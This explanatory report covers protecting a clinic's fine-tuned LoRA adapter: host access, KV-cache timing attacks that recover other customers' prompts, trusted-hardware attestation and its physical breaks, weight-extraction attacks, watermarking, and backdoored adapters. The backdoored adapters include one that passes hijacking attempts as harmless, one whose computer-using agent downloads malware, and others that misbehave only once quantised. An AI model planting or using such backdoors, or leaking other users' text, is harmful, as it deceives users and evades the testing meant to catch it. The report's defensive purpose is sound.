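- Which staff can open customers' weights, for what reasons, and does the host log each time they do?
- Who holds the key to the stored file? If the clinic holds it, withdrawing the key makes stored copies unreadable, but not a copy that the host has already decrypted.
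- Can the clinic download an adapter that it trained on the host's service? If not, moving to another host means training again.
- How soon after cancellation does the host delete the adapter, the training messages and the backups?

If the host gives good answers and keeps to them, fewer people can copy the adapter, but the clinic can't check from outside whether it does keep to them. POST, the method for moving a soft prompt to a provider's model, hides the training data from a host but still gives it the finished prompt.

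### What customers of one host share

The clinic's base model takes up 16 GB and its adapter 14 MB, so a host can serve 100 such customers from one copy of the base and 1.4 GB of adapters. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes companies that run thousands of adapters this way and load each into the graphics processor (GPU) as requests arrive. Some servers process requests for different adapters in the same batch. Customers may therefore share the base weights and the GPU's memory and processing time.

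They may also share a cache. As a model processes text, each layer computes a key vector and a value vector for every token. Servers store these vectors because the model uses them again for all later tokens. When a new request starts with the same text as an earlier one, the server reuses the stored vectors for that text and answers sooner.

The delay tells an outsider whether someone has already sent a given text. In Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, a 7-billion-weight model took 149.6 milliseconds to start answering a request with a new 2,119-token opening, and 32.8 milliseconds when the opening was in the cache. Addagada reviews three attacks that use this difference:

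- PromptPeek identifies which of a list of likely prompts another customer has used. It succeeded 99 to 100 per cent of the time on SGLang, a widely used server program.
- EarlyBird reconstructs a prompt one token at a time. It needs a cache that stores single tokens, and the newer version of vLLM that Addagada tested no longer allows this. By default, vLLM stores blocks of 16 tokens, and an attacker would have to guess all 16 at once.
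- InputSnatch fills in the blanks in a template that the attacker knows. Under realistic limits on time and requests, it recovered diseases 62 per cent of the time and descriptions of symptoms 13.5 per cent of the time.

Larger blocks don't help much when messages follow a template. If a portal form always begins "Repeat prescription for", followed by a drug and a date of birth, an attacker with a particular patient in mind can test a combination of drug and date of birth with a single request.

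An adapter changes the stored vectors, so a server that reused one adapter's cache for another would give wrong answers. The main risk to the clinic therefore comes from its own customers. The neighbouring practice, for example, could test whether a patient of another practice had sent a particular form through the sorter.

This would be difficult with short messages. In Addagada's measurements, the cache saved about 0.055 milliseconds per token, or roughly 3 milliseconds for a 60-token message. The attacker can't average out the noise by repeating a guess, because the first attempt puts the guess in the cache. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) found that under heavy traffic a cached answer can be as slow as a new one.

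A server can stop these leaks by mixing a secret value for each customer into the labels it uses to look up cache entries, so that one customer's guess never matches another customer's entry. vLLM offers this setting. *Mirage* (2026) notes that fully separate caches lose the time saved by sharing common openings. Addagada suggests adding the secret only where private text begins, and estimates that this keeps about 93 per cent of the saving when customers share a 2,000-token opening. Addagada tested the defence only in simulation. The clinic also has to set it up itself, with the portal supplying a different secret for each practice, because the host knows the clinic as a single customer.

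These attacks recover text, and leaks of the adapters themselves seem to have received less attention. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) found that loading an adapter took 4.4 seconds on average in an image-generation service. A customer might be able to tell from this delay whether anyone had used an adapter recently, but the paper doesn't demonstrate this attack.

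Separate partitions on one GPU can also leak information. *PAGE404* (2026) showed that a program on one partition of an Nvidia GH200 could tell which of ten workloads was running on another with 94 per cent accuracy, when the workloads used a particular kind of memory. This attack reveals the type of work but no weights. *Kraken* (2026) uses a GPU's electromagnetic emissions to attack the weights directly, and notes that with LoRA the attacker needs only the small part that training changed.

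### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer that the computer's operator should not be able to read or alter. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a software computer that runs inside a real one. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the host never has. Nvidia extends the protection to its GPUs, but *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) notes that the H100 still depends on a trusted Intel or AMD processor beside it.

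The clinic also needs to know that its adapter is going to a protected machine running the right program. The hardware gives evidence of this through attestation, a signed report on the software the machine loaded. In *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, Li, Ma and Yan (2026) built a service for private adapters that uses attestation. For the clinic, the service would work as follows.

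1. The clinic uploads its adapter in encrypted form and keeps the key. The host starts a protected virtual machine with software that the clinic has approved.
2. The processor computes a hash of that software and signs a report. The report also identifies the public key that the virtual machine uses for its network connection.
3. The clinic checks the signature and the hash, and confirms that it is connected to the machine in the report. Only then does it send the key to the adapter.
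4. A practice runs the same checks before it sends a patient's message.

The host then supplies the computer without seeing the adapter or the messages. When Li and colleagues altered the application or the start-up settings on real TDX hardware, the checks failed before anyone released a secret. The protected service's output was identical to that of ordinary processing in all 400 test dialogues.

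The researchers' cloud machine, however, reported that its security components were out of date. A strict policy would have rejected the machine, so they configured their software to accept that status. A clinic could easily face the same choice between relaxing a check and finding another host.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) states that attestation shows which code the machine loaded, but not whether that code is correct. If the approved program writes patients' messages to an unencrypted log, the attestation report will still be valid.

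#### What the protection costs

Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai ran the same workloads on Nvidia B200 GPUs with the protection on and off. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) reports a separate measurement on the older H100.

| Workload | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| Answering on one B200, corrected software | under 1% |
| Answering on one B200, software as supplied | 35–39% |
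| Answering on four B200s | about 1.5% |
| Answering on eight B200s | about 3% |
| Training on eight B200s | 10–13% |
| Answering on H100 | 4–8% |

Most of the difference between the first two rows comes from how the processor sends work to the GPU. With the protection on, each instruction travels through an encrypted channel and takes about 12 microseconds longer. In a synthetic test, a server that sent about 181 instructions per token step took 2.41 times as long with the protection on. When the server recorded the whole step in advance and sent it as one instruction, it took only 1.04 times as long.

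Asad and Grunseid also link the 30 to 40 per cent losses to jobs that read a lot of text and write very little, as the sorter does. Much of that cost comes from encrypted traffic between GPUs, and the clinic's model fits on one. With 20 practices that each send 40 messages a day, the sorter handles 800 messages, or one every 108 seconds. Even a 40 per cent loss would hardly matter. The clinic might not need a protected GPU at all, since Li and colleagues ran their whole service on an Intel processor. (Their service took only 0.94 per cent longer than ordinary processing, but both ran inside the same protected machine, so this figure leaves out the cost of TDX.)

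#### Attacks on trusted hardware

In autumn 2025, researchers published several physical attacks that each needed less than 1,000 dollars of equipment. The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* dates WireTap to 30 September and TEE.fail to 28 October. According to SecurityWeek, WireTap and a third attack, Battering RAM, work only on the older DDR4 memory, while TEE.fail works on DDR5 and so affects the latest Intel and AMD protections.

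In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues placed a device between a server's memory and its processor and recorded the encrypted traffic. The encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address produces the same ciphertext until the key changes. This let them build a dictionary of ciphertexts for known values and recognise those values later. They watched the processor sign a report and from that recovered the secret key that Intel's attestation depends on.

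Anyone with that key can sign a report for a machine that has no protection. Chuang and colleagues also passed the check by presenting another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own, while running GPU workloads unprotected. A host that did this to the clinic would receive the key to the adapter and every later message.

Intel has indicated that a software update can't fix the encryption in current processors. Intel and AMD consider physical attacks outside the scope of their products' protection. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that machines in guarded data centres resist such attacks better, because the attacker has to install a device on the machine. That helps against thieves and individual technicians, but the cloud company controls the building, so the clinic still has to trust it not to tamper with its own servers. A customer can reduce the risk by accepting reports only from specific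 processors it knows are in a secure location.

In May 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* described how to extract a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors using only software, without physical access. The chip uses that secret to derive the keys that sign its attestation reports. The clinic should check which generation of processor a host uses before relying on the host's attestation report.

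### Adapters on phones and laptops

An app that sorts messages on a patient's phone doesn't have to send them to a server, but it gives every user a copy of the adapter. *TZ-LLM* (2025) cites an earlier study that found most mobile apps left their models unprotected. The others only encrypted the files, so attackers could still read the weights from memory while the app ran.

Phones have TEEs too, but these are usually too slow and have too little memory to run a whole language model. Many designs therefore keep only the lighter operations inside the TEE. The phone's ordinary GPU does the large multiplications with disguised weights, and the TEE corrects the results.

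Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, show that the weight disguises in seven published designs are all special cases of one formula:

W̃ = (W + S + L)DΠ.

Here W is a secret weight matrix and W̃ is what the GPU receives. S changes a few entries, L adds a low-rank matrix, D rescales the columns, and Π reorders them.

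These steps are weak because fine-tuning usually changes the public base weights very little and none of the steps mixes one column with another. Suppose the base model has the columns (3, 4) and (4, −3), and fine-tuning turns the first into (3.1, 4). The disguise multiplies this column by 5 and moves it, so the attacker sees (15.5, 20) in an unfamiliar position. Its cosine similarity, which measures whether two columns point the same way, is 0.9999 with (3, 4) and 0.02 with (4, −3), so the attacker can tell that it came from (3, 4). Shrinking it to the length of (3, 4) gives (3.06, 3.95), which is close to the secret (3.1, 4).

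The added masks S and L make this harder. Some designs also replace L regularly, but each replacement gives the attacker another view of the same weights. Zhou and colleagues' attack, Collapse, needs four views to work out L and subtract it. It then corrects the remaining errors by training briefly on at most 1 per cent as many labelled examples as the owner used.

They tested Collapse on four models with up to 1.5 billion weights and four classification tasks. The copies averaged about 90 per cent accuracy, whichever disguise the owner used. An attacker with the undisguised weights got 91.1 per cent, and one who trained the public base model on the same examples got 62.5 per cent. The 62.5 per cent figure may be too low, because on sentiment, where guessing scores 50 per cent, the trained base model scored between 51 and 70 per cent despite about 670 training examples. A better-trained base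 would shrink the attack's advantage, but the copies would still be nearly as good as the originals.

Zhou and colleagues propose a stronger disguise that mixes both rows and columns. It reduced the copies' average accuracy to 62.2 per cent, but they did not adapt the attack to it and do not claim that it is secure in general. It is also slow. In their prototype, one block of the small model BERT took about 900 milliseconds, of which the GPU was working for about 5. The older disguises were about as slow.

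The clinic's base weights are public, so the GPU could hold them openly while the TEE computed only BAx, but the numbers that pass from layer to layer would still need disguising. The GPU handles those numbers, which depend on the adapter and can reveal it. Computing BAx would take about 6.8 million multiplications per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for the base. Li and colleagues describe LoRATEE, a 2025 system that keeps private adapters in a TEE and masks the numbers that leave it. They tested it on simulated protected hardware.

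*LoREnc* (2026) encrypts parts of the base model as well as the adapters and keeps the keys in protected hardware. It claims practical resistance to known extraction methods but leaves physical attacks and leaked keys out of scope. If the clinic would not be willing to publish an adapter, none of the schemes here gives it a good reason to put that adapter on patients' phones.

### Training on a partner's data without revealing the adapter

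The second clinic has a set of sorted messages that could improve the first clinic's adapter. Ordinary joint training would give both clinics the improved adapter, but suppose the first wants to keep its adapter to itself and the second won't show anyone its messages.

Several papers already claim to handle this case. Their protocols hide the data from the adapter's owner but show the data's owner some results from each training step. SAP reveals hidden representations, the vectors that the adapted layers output, while PrivTuner and SecP-Tuning reveal only logits.

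Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *VeilTune*, show that these results are enough to copy the adapter. The data owner starts with an empty adapter θ̂ of the same shape and adjusts it to minimise

Σ ‖g(X; θ̂) − o‖²,

where X is the batch of examples, o is what the protocol revealed about them, and g is what the copy produces for them. The target was a rank-4 adapter on RoBERTa-large, with 131,072 trained numbers. Hidden representations give the attacker at least 1,024 numbers for each example, while sorting reviews into positive and negative gives only two logits.

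The table shows how often the copy agreed with the original after one training step on 32 examples. In the last column, the attacker also added 512 public sentences to the batch. "Trained alone" is a model that the data owner trained on its own labelled examples, without the protocol.

| Task | Trained alone | Hidden representations (SAP) | Logits (PrivTuner) | Logits, with 512 extra sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
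| Film reviews (SST-2) | 90.6% | 99.2% | 93.2% | 97.8% |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 92.2% | 99.5% | 93.8% | 98.3% |
| News topics (AG News) | 89.8% | 98.6% | 90.0% | 95.3% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (RTE) | 72.4% | 93.0% | 66.7% | 87.8% |

The attack on hidden representations is convincing. On film reviews, the copy it produced disagreed with the original model on 0.8 per cent of inputs, compared with 9.4 per cent for a model trained alone. On RTE, the hardest task, disagreement fell from 27.6 per cent for the model trained alone to 7 per cent for the copy.

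The paper's abstract reports that logits from a batch of 32 yield about 94 per cent agreement. That figure comes from SecP-Tuning on film reviews, where the copy reached 94.3 per cent using the 512 extra sentences. Without them, it reached 91.0 per cent, against 88.1 for a model trained alone. On RTE, logits from the 32 examples alone produced a copy worse than the model the data owner could have trained by itself. But the protocols don't forbid adding sentences, so a curious partner could do it unnoticed. The attack is then essentially the same as copying a model by querying it, which any user of a service that returns logits could attempt.

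#### Computing on secret shares

VeilTune keeps every value that depends on the adapter hidden from the data owner during training. It uses secure multi-party computation, in which two parties calculate with numbers that neither can see. The method splits each secret number into two random-looking shares, one for each party.

To see how this works, count modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits. (VeilTune counts modulo 2⁶⁴.) The second clinic splits its secret 7 into 62 and 45, which add up to 107, or 07. It keeps 62 and sends 45. The first clinic splits its own secret 5 into 81 and 24, and sends 81. Neither share reveals anything alone. To add the secrets, each clinic adds the shares it holds:

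- second clinic: 62 + 81 = 143, so 43
- first clinic: 45 + 24 = 69

43 plus 69 is 112, so the answer is 12 modulo 100. Multiplying a secret by a public number is just as easy, which is useful because most of the model's weights are public.

Multiplying two secrets needs help from a dealer. The dealer picks random numbers, say a = 4 and b = 9, and gives the clinics shares of a, b and their product, 36. The clinics jointly reveal only the differences 7 − 4 = 3 and 5 − 9 = −4, which tell them nothing because they don't know a or b. Then

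7 × 5 = 36 + 3 × 9 + (−4) × 4 + 3 × (−4) = 35.

Each clinic can calculate its share of this result from the shares it already has. But the dealer knows a, so if the dealer talks to the first clinic, they can add 3 and 4 to learn the second clinic's secret.

#### How VeilTune trains an adapter

1. The data owner runs its messages through the lower layers of the public base model, which have no adapter.
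2. It splits the resulting vectors and the labels into shares. The adapter's owner splits the adapter in the same way.
3. The two parties run the remaining layers on the shares, then compute the error and the gradient.
4. They update the shared adapter and return to step 2 with the next batch.
5. After the last step, the data owner sends its share of the finished adapter to the adapter's owner, who puts the two shares together.

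The main difficulty is rounding. After each multiplication, both parties drop the last 16 binary digits of their shares. Very occasionally this makes the result wrong by about 2³², and since one training step involves millions of multiplications, some steps go wrong. The parties therefore check, on shares, whether any entry in the gradient is larger than 10. The answer is a secret bit o, equal to 1 if the step is sound and 0 if it isn't. They then replace each stored number ω with

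ω + o(ω′ − ω),

where ω′ is the proposed new value. When o is 0, nothing changes, and neither party learns that the step failed. VeilTune skipped about 10 per cent of steps on film reviews and half on Yelp, whose texts are longer. When Xie and colleagues turned skipping off on RTE, accuracy fell from 65.7 per cent to 52.7, close to guessing.

#### Accuracy and cost

The researchers trained on 16 examples per class. They ran the two parties on separate servers, each with one A100 GPU, and simulated either a fast local network or a slower internet connection of 200 megabits per second.

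| Task | Ordinary training | VeilTune | SecP-Tuning | Time, local network | Time, internet | Data sent per party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 86.7% | 86.4% | 88.1% | 2.5 hours | 27.7 hours | 3.9 TB |
| Business reviews | 92.0% | 90.3% | 85.2% | 11.8 hours | 126.2 hours | 20.5 TB |
| News topics | 87.6% | 87.0% | 81.3% | 6.1 hours | 68.1 hours | 10.7 TB |
| RTE | 66.5% | 65.0% | 53.0% | 6.5 hours | 68.4 hours | 11.4 TB |

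VeilTune was only 0.3 to 1.7 points less accurate than ordinary training on the same examples. SecP-Tuning did better than VeilTune on film reviews but worse on the other three tasks. VeilTune was also 3.5 times as fast as SecP-Tuning on film reviews, although SecP-Tuning's developers reported its times from their own hardware.

The accuracy tests apparently began with an untrained adapter, so they show that VeilTune can learn from a few dozen examples. They don't show how well it improves an already good adapter, which is what the clinic wants to do.

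Training at the clinic's scale would take much more time and data transfer. If the second clinic supplied 20,000 messages and training used each one three times in batches of 32, it would take 1,875 steps. A step on news topics, where the average text has 56 tokens, took 146 seconds on the local network and 1,634 seconds over the internet. At those speeds, training would take about 76 hours on the local network or 35 days over the internet, and each party would send 134 TB. The clinic's model also has more than 20 times as many weights as RoBERTa-large, so the real figures would be higher.

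The guarantee assumes that both parties follow the protocol and that the dealer doesn't help either of them cheat, so it doesn't cover a partner that tampers with the computation, as the dishonest server in MineGrad does. VeilTune also reveals the length of each message. The first clinic receives the finished adapter, so it can run membership attacks on the adapter to learn about the second clinic's patients. The protocol doesn't add the noise that differential privacy would need to limit these attacks.

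The two clinics could instead train inside trusted hardware that both have checked. In the tests on eight B200s, that made training 10 to 13 per cent slower. Unlike VeilTune, it requires trust in the chip maker and in whoever physically controls the server. For a model as large as the clinic's, it is the more practical choice today.

### Comparing the protections

None of these methods stops a customer from copying the sorter by querying it.

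| Protection | Keeps out | Requires trust in | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted storage and the host's terms | People who steal stored files | The host and its staff | Little |
| A separate cache secret for each practice | Other practices that try to detect patients' messages by timing | The host's software and the clinic's portal | Some of the time saved by caching |
| Trusted hardware in a data centre | The host's administrators, and intruders in its systems | The chip maker, the approved software and the host's physical security | 1–8% of speed when well configured, up to about 40% when not |
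| Disguised weights on a phone | Users who don't know the published attacks | The phone's TEE and the secrecy of the disguise | About 0.9 seconds per block of a small model in one prototype |
| VeilTune | The data owner from the adapter, and the adapter's owner from the raw messages | Both parties to follow the protocol, and a dealer who helps neither cheat | 2.5–11.8 hours and 3.9–20.5 TB per party for a few dozen examples on a small model |

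## Publishing adapter files and using those of others

An owner who publishes an adapter can no longer hide it or take it back. Anyone can download the clinic's file, guess at its subject matter, train it further or merge it with other adapters. The clinic can still keep evidence that it made the file, in case another company sells the adapter as its own.

The simplest evidence is a dated record. Before publication, the clinic computes the file's cryptographic hash, a short string that practically no other file shares, and deposits it with a notary or in a public log. This proves that the clinic had the file on that day. But changing a single number in the file produces a completely different hash, so the record can't link an altered copy to the original. For that, the owner needs a mark that remains in the file after it is altered.

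### Marks in the weights

A white-box mark is in the trained numbers, so the owner needs the suspect's file to check for it. Oh, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, designed one for LoRA. The owner puts a secret square matrix C between the two factors, so that the layer computes

h = W₀x + BCAx.

Training keeps C fixed and adjusts B and A to work with it. Some batches use a second secret matrix, Cₚ, in place of C. Afterwards the owner splits C into two matrices whose product is C, multiplies one into B and the other into A, and publishes the results. The file looks like any other LoRA adapter. The owner keeps the original B, A, C and Cₚ.

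To check a suspect's adapter, the owner multiplies the product of its matrices by the pseudo-inverses of B and A, which cancels B and A and leaves C. At rank 1, C is a single number. If B is the column (1, 2), C is 2 and A is the row (3, 1), the published product has the rows (6, 2) and (12, 4), and the owner recovers 2. But a forger can claim to have started from the column (0.4, 0.8), the row (3, 1) and the secret number 5, which give the same product. Oh and colleagues therefore recommend this test only for an owner's private use.

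To settle ownership disputes, they propose a test that uses both secret matrices, C and Cₚ. The claimant gives the judge B, A, C and Cₚ. The judge confirms that BCA equals the suspect's weights, then replaces C with Cₚ and measures accuracy again. Accuracy should hardly change if the claimant is the real owner, who trained with both matrices, but should fall sharply if a forger made up the second one. With the real matrices, it went from 82.2 to 82.7 per cent on Llama 2 7B and from 84.2 to 87.9 per cent on Mistral 7B.

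This test requires an exact match with the suspect's weights, so a thief could defeat it by training the adapter for one more step, unless the judge allows some difference. The procedure as written also requires only that the two matrices produce different weights, so a forger could submit a second matrix almost identical to the first while barely changing the accuracy. An owner can counter this forgery by depositing hashes of all four matrices before publication.

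The private test survives alteration much better. Oh and colleagues could still detect the mark until they had set 99.9 per cent of the adapter's weights to zero, which wrecked its accuracy. The mark also survived another full pass of training, on the same or different data, and a cut in the adapter's rank from 32 to 1. Their main tests do not cover merging with other adapters.

The paper reports no loss of performance from the mark, but its results are mixed. Average accuracy on common-sense questions rose from 85.1 to 85.9 per cent on Llama 3 8B, while accuracy on questions about images fell from 66.9 to 63.1 per cent. With the mark, training on Llama 2 7B took 19.6 hours instead of 12.

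### Marks in the answers

If a thief runs a stolen adapter behind an interface, the owner can't inspect its weights. The owner can prepare for this with a black-box mark, by training the adapter to give chosen responses to certain inputs that ordinary users would never send. The owner can later send those inputs to a suspected service and count how often it gives the chosen responses.

Merging is a particular problem because people routinely add adapters together. *LoRAGuard* (Lv, Xiahou and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which merging with just one other adapter made a planted response 19.49 per cent less successful. The paper's own method trains the mark while randomly switching other adapters on the base model on and off. It also plants a second mark that appears when someone subtracts the adapter, as people do to remove a skill from a model.

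Lv and colleagues tested this on an adapter that sorts film reviews with Flan-T5-large, a small language model. With three other adapters merged in, both marks worked every time. With nine, one mark worked every time and the other 68.33 per cent of the time, but the merged model's accuracy on the reviews fell to 59 per cent, so it would be of little use to a thief. After they set 90 per cent of the parameters to zero, one mark worked nearly always and the other more than 80 per cent of the time.

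An owner with many models can train a mark once, in an adapter of its own, and add it to each of them. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Effectiveness of LoRA-FP for Seamless Transfer Implantation of Fingerprints*, did this with two existing kinds of mark, called IF and UTF, on a 7-billion-weight mathematics model. Unmarked models never gave the marked responses. The table shows how often the marked model gave them after various alterations:

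| Alteration | IF mark | UTF mark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Training on Dolly, 3,000 or 10,000 examples | 90% or 50% | 35% or 70% |
| Training on Alpaca, 3,000 or 10,000 examples | 70% or 50% | 25% or 20% |
| Training on ShareGPT, 3,000 or 6,000 examples | 0% or 0% | 5% or 5% |
| Removing 5 or 20% of the model, four methods | 30–100% | 90–100% |

The choice of training data mattered more than the amount. Both marks almost disappeared after training on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Xu and colleagues also merged the marked model with a chat model in four ways and found that marks added through an adapter lasted better than marks trained directly into the model.

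An owner can also put a mark directly into a working adapter. *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (2024) tested this on three models, including Llama 3 8B. Establishing ownership took at most two attempts, and the adapters' performance dropped by less than 2 per cent.

Most of these experiments simulate a thief who alters the adapter without knowing how the mark works. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) designed attacks against particular schemes and completely bypassed most of those it examined. A company selling the clinic's sorter could, for example, refuse any message that doesn't look like a patient's. The clinic could write more natural test messages, but a real patient might then send a similar message and have it misclassified.

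### How much a match proves

Suppose that an unrelated model gives the marked response to any one test input 1 per cent of the time, and that its responses to different inputs are independent. The chance that it matches on all five of five inputs is

0.01⁵ = 0.0000000001,

or one in ten billion. A match on all five would then be overwhelming evidence that the suspect's model came from the owner's.

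The figure can be far off if the responses aren't independent. If one unrelated model in a thousand has a tendency that produces all five responses, perhaps because its developer used the same public training data, the chance of a full match is at least one in a thousand. The 1 per cent also needs checking. The mark in LoRAGuard's film-review sorter is the answer "negative", one of only two possible answers, so an unmarked sorter might easily give it half the time.

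The clinic's sorter has only five answers, but the clinic can make the matches independent by inventing 15 odd messages and picking the marked class for each at random. An unrelated sorter's answers can't depend on random choices that its developer never saw, so it matches each one with a probability of 1 in 5, regardless of any biases it has. It would match all 15 about once in 30 billion tries.

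By planting more messages, the clinic can allow for damage to the mark. If it plants 30 and a thief's further training erases half, the stolen sorter should still match on about 18, made up of the 15 that survive and about three of the erased ones matched by chance. An unrelated sorter would match on 18 or more about once in 500,000 tries.

(A mark like this is deliberate memorisation, which differentially private training suppresses. The clinic can add the mark after private training, using only invented messages. This doesn't weaken the guarantee for patients, because it uses no more of their data.)

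#### Who chose the test inputs

A dishonest claimant could try 1,000 inputs on a competitor's model. If each had a 1 per cent chance of matching, about ten would match, and the claimant could present five of those as a secret mark. Choosing inputs can mislead other kinds of test too. HuRef identifies a model from its weights and a set of input tokens. By choosing the tokens, *SELF* (2025) made Qwen1.5-7B look under HuRef as if it came from Llama 2 7B, an unrelated model.

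Registering the inputs in advance prevents the claimant from picking them afterwards, but it doesn't rule out false claims. *FIT-Print* (2025) describes a developer who registers, with a valid timestamp, inputs paired with responses that many independent models would also give, and can then claim any of those models. This no longer works if a registrar picks the responses at random, as a neutral party could for the clinic's 30 messages. A judge should also try the same inputs on several models that nobody suspects.

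Once the owner reveals the test inputs in a dispute, they may be useless in the next one. *iSeal* (2025) points out that a thief who learns a test input can share it with others, who can then train their own copies not to respond to it. Its solution uses a secret encoder that the owner keeps outside the model. A simpler precaution is to plant 90 test inputs and reveal only 30 in each dispute.

A thief can also add a second mark to the stolen adapter, since Xu and colleagues found that two marks in one model both worked every time. The thief's version would then contain both marks, while the clinic's earlier, registered version would contain only the clinic's mark. This difference shows which version came first, but it doesn't show that the later user did anything wrong, because the licence may have allowed the use.

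### Which copies carry a mark

All these marks are meant to show that someone used the adapter file. A competitor who instead trains a functional copy on the sorter's answers produces new weights, which should not contain SEAL's secret matrix. The copy picks up a black-box mark only if the competitor happens to query the marked inputs or very similar ones. Lv and colleagues say their work does not focus on resisting this kind of copying, though they suggest borrowing techniques from watermarks that do. Marks planted in ordinary answers are meant for copies made by querying, but they didn't work reliably in Liu and colleagues' benchmark.

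Publishing the file widens this gap. Anyone who has it can collect millions of answers on their own machine, without an account or a query limit, and train an unmarked copy on them. A mark will therefore mostly identify people who reuse the file and make little effort to hide it.

### What ordinary checks miss

Lv and colleagues embed their marks with methods developed for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger chosen by an attacker. The same training that makes an adapter identify its owner can make a moderation adapter approve banned text, so recipients have reason to be careful.

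The clinic, for instance, might want to merge its own adapter with one from a stranger that is said to recognise urgent symptoms. Running the stranger's adapter on a few thousand sorted messages can't reveal a backdoor if none of the messages contains the trigger.

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained adapters to detect messages meant to hijack a language model's instructions. A clean adapter and a backdoored one each classified 95.7 per cent of the test messages correctly. When the trigger was present, the backdoored adapter labelled all 60 hijacking attempts as harmless.

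Reading the output carefully may not help either. In *The Philosopher's Stone*, Dong, Xue and colleagues (2025) built malicious adapters for models with 6 to 33 billion weights. Without the trigger, the adapters produced the attacker's text less than 1 per cent of the time. Human raters could barely tell the malicious models' answers from those of clean models, and rated the malicious models' answers slightly higher for quality. In one demonstration, a model that could operate a computer downloaded malware in up to 86 per cent of attempts after a normal-looking command.

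Dong and colleagues then tried three defences:

- They compared the largest singular values in the adapters' weights. The malicious adapters stood out from those on a public site, but clean adapters trained with the same settings looked just like them.
- They sent 600 prompts of the general kind that the attacker had targeted. At most 3.67 per cent drew the attacker's text, and for most adapters the rate was 1 per cent or less, close to the rate on harmless prompts.
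- They trained three of the malicious adapters further on clean data, for up to twice the original number of steps. The backdoors still worked most of the time.

#### Merging and compression

Two adapters that each pass their tests can fail when merged, even if neither was built to cause harm. Suppose the base model scores an urgent message 1.0 points higher for "urgent" than for "appointments", and each adapter lowers that lead by 0.6. With either adapter alone, "urgent" still leads by 0.4 points. With both merged, "appointments" leads by 0.2 points and the model misclassifies the message.

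Merging adapters sometimes weakens a deliberate backdoor. When Dong and colleagues merged a simple malicious adapter with benign ones, the backdoor's success rate often fell from almost 100 per cent to nearly zero. But a malicious adapter they designed for merging still worked 80 to 100 per cent of the time.

Compression can also make an adapter behave differently in use than in testing. To save memory, many organisations quantise the base model, which means rounding each weight to one of a few values. At 4 bits per weight, the clinic's base model would shrink from 16 GB to about 4 GB. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, built adapters that behave well on the original base model and badly on the rounded one. The attacker doesn't alter the base model, and the attack needs no special wording in the input.

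The table shows how often the adapters produced the attacker's preferred decision on the targeted kind of input. The ranges cover five ways of rounding to 4 bits.

| Task and base model | Honest adapter, 4-bit base | Malicious adapter, original base | Malicious adapter, 4-bit base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content moderation, Llama 3.1 8B | 7–10% | 7% | 48–94% |
| Financial sentiment, Mistral 7B | 0–4% | 1% | 94–100% |
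| Choosing a software function, Qwen3 4B | 0% | 0% | 88–98% |

On the original base, the malicious adapters were also as accurate as the honest ones, and sometimes more accurate. The attack worked less reliably with 4-bit tools that the attacker hadn't prepared for, but its success rate was still 40 to 78 per cent. With 8-bit rounding, the success rate was 12 to 16 per cent.

All of these attacks come from laboratories. Dong and colleagues found no reports of malicious adapters on a vulnerability platform that Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing adapters, had recommended. That is only mildly reassuring, since the usual checks would have missed adapters like theirs.

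### Checks before accepting an adapter

The clinic should first check who made the adapter. Dong and colleagues advise against using adapters from unknown developers, and want every model and adapter to have a traceable identity so that a site can warn users and withdraw it. Digital signatures support this. The publisher computes the file's hash and signs it with a private key, and the recipient verifies the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show that the adapter is safe, because an attacker can sign a malicious file too. The recipient also has to get the public key from a source it trusts, such as the publisher's own website, and not from the download page.

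The file format also matters, because some older formats, including Python's pickle, can contain instructions that run as soon as someone opens the file. The safetensors format stores only numbers and their labels. Li, Zhu and colleagues cite a 2024 evaluation of public model sites by Zhao and others, which found malicious files among hundreds of thousands of hosted models. The clinic should refuse any adapter that comes in an unsafe format or needs the publisher's own code to load. This protects its computers, but a safe format does not remove a backdoor in the numbers.

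#### Testing what will actually run

The clinic then needs to test the adapter with the exact base model, rounding method, prompt, adapter strength and merged adapters it will deploy. Li, Zhu and colleagues propose running the same sorted messages through the original and the rounded base model, both with the adapter attached. For each correct class, the tester counts the messages that the adapter gets right on the original base but wrong on the rounded one. The tester rejects the adapter if these messages exceed a set share of any class.

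With 60 messages per class, this comparison caught the malicious adapters in 99 to 100 per cent of trials and rejected honest ones in 0 to 4 per cent. The tolerances were generous, at 12.5 per cent for moderation and 50 per cent for the other two tasks, so a narrower attack could stay below them. If chest pain accounted for 3 of the 60 urgent messages, an adapter that targeted only chest pain could get all three wrong and reach only 5 per cent. The clinic should therefore test each dangerous symptom separately. It should also check the errors on the rounded base by themselves, because the comparison won't reveal an ordinary backdoor, which behaves the same on both versions.

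After any merge, the clinic has to rerun its safety tests, even if every adapter came from someone it trusts. In their survey of fine-tuning security, Li, Liu and colleagues found that training on entirely harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals of dangerous requests, and that defences built for one stage of a model's lifecycle rarely work against attacks from another. For the sorter, the most important safety test measures the share of urgent messages it misses.

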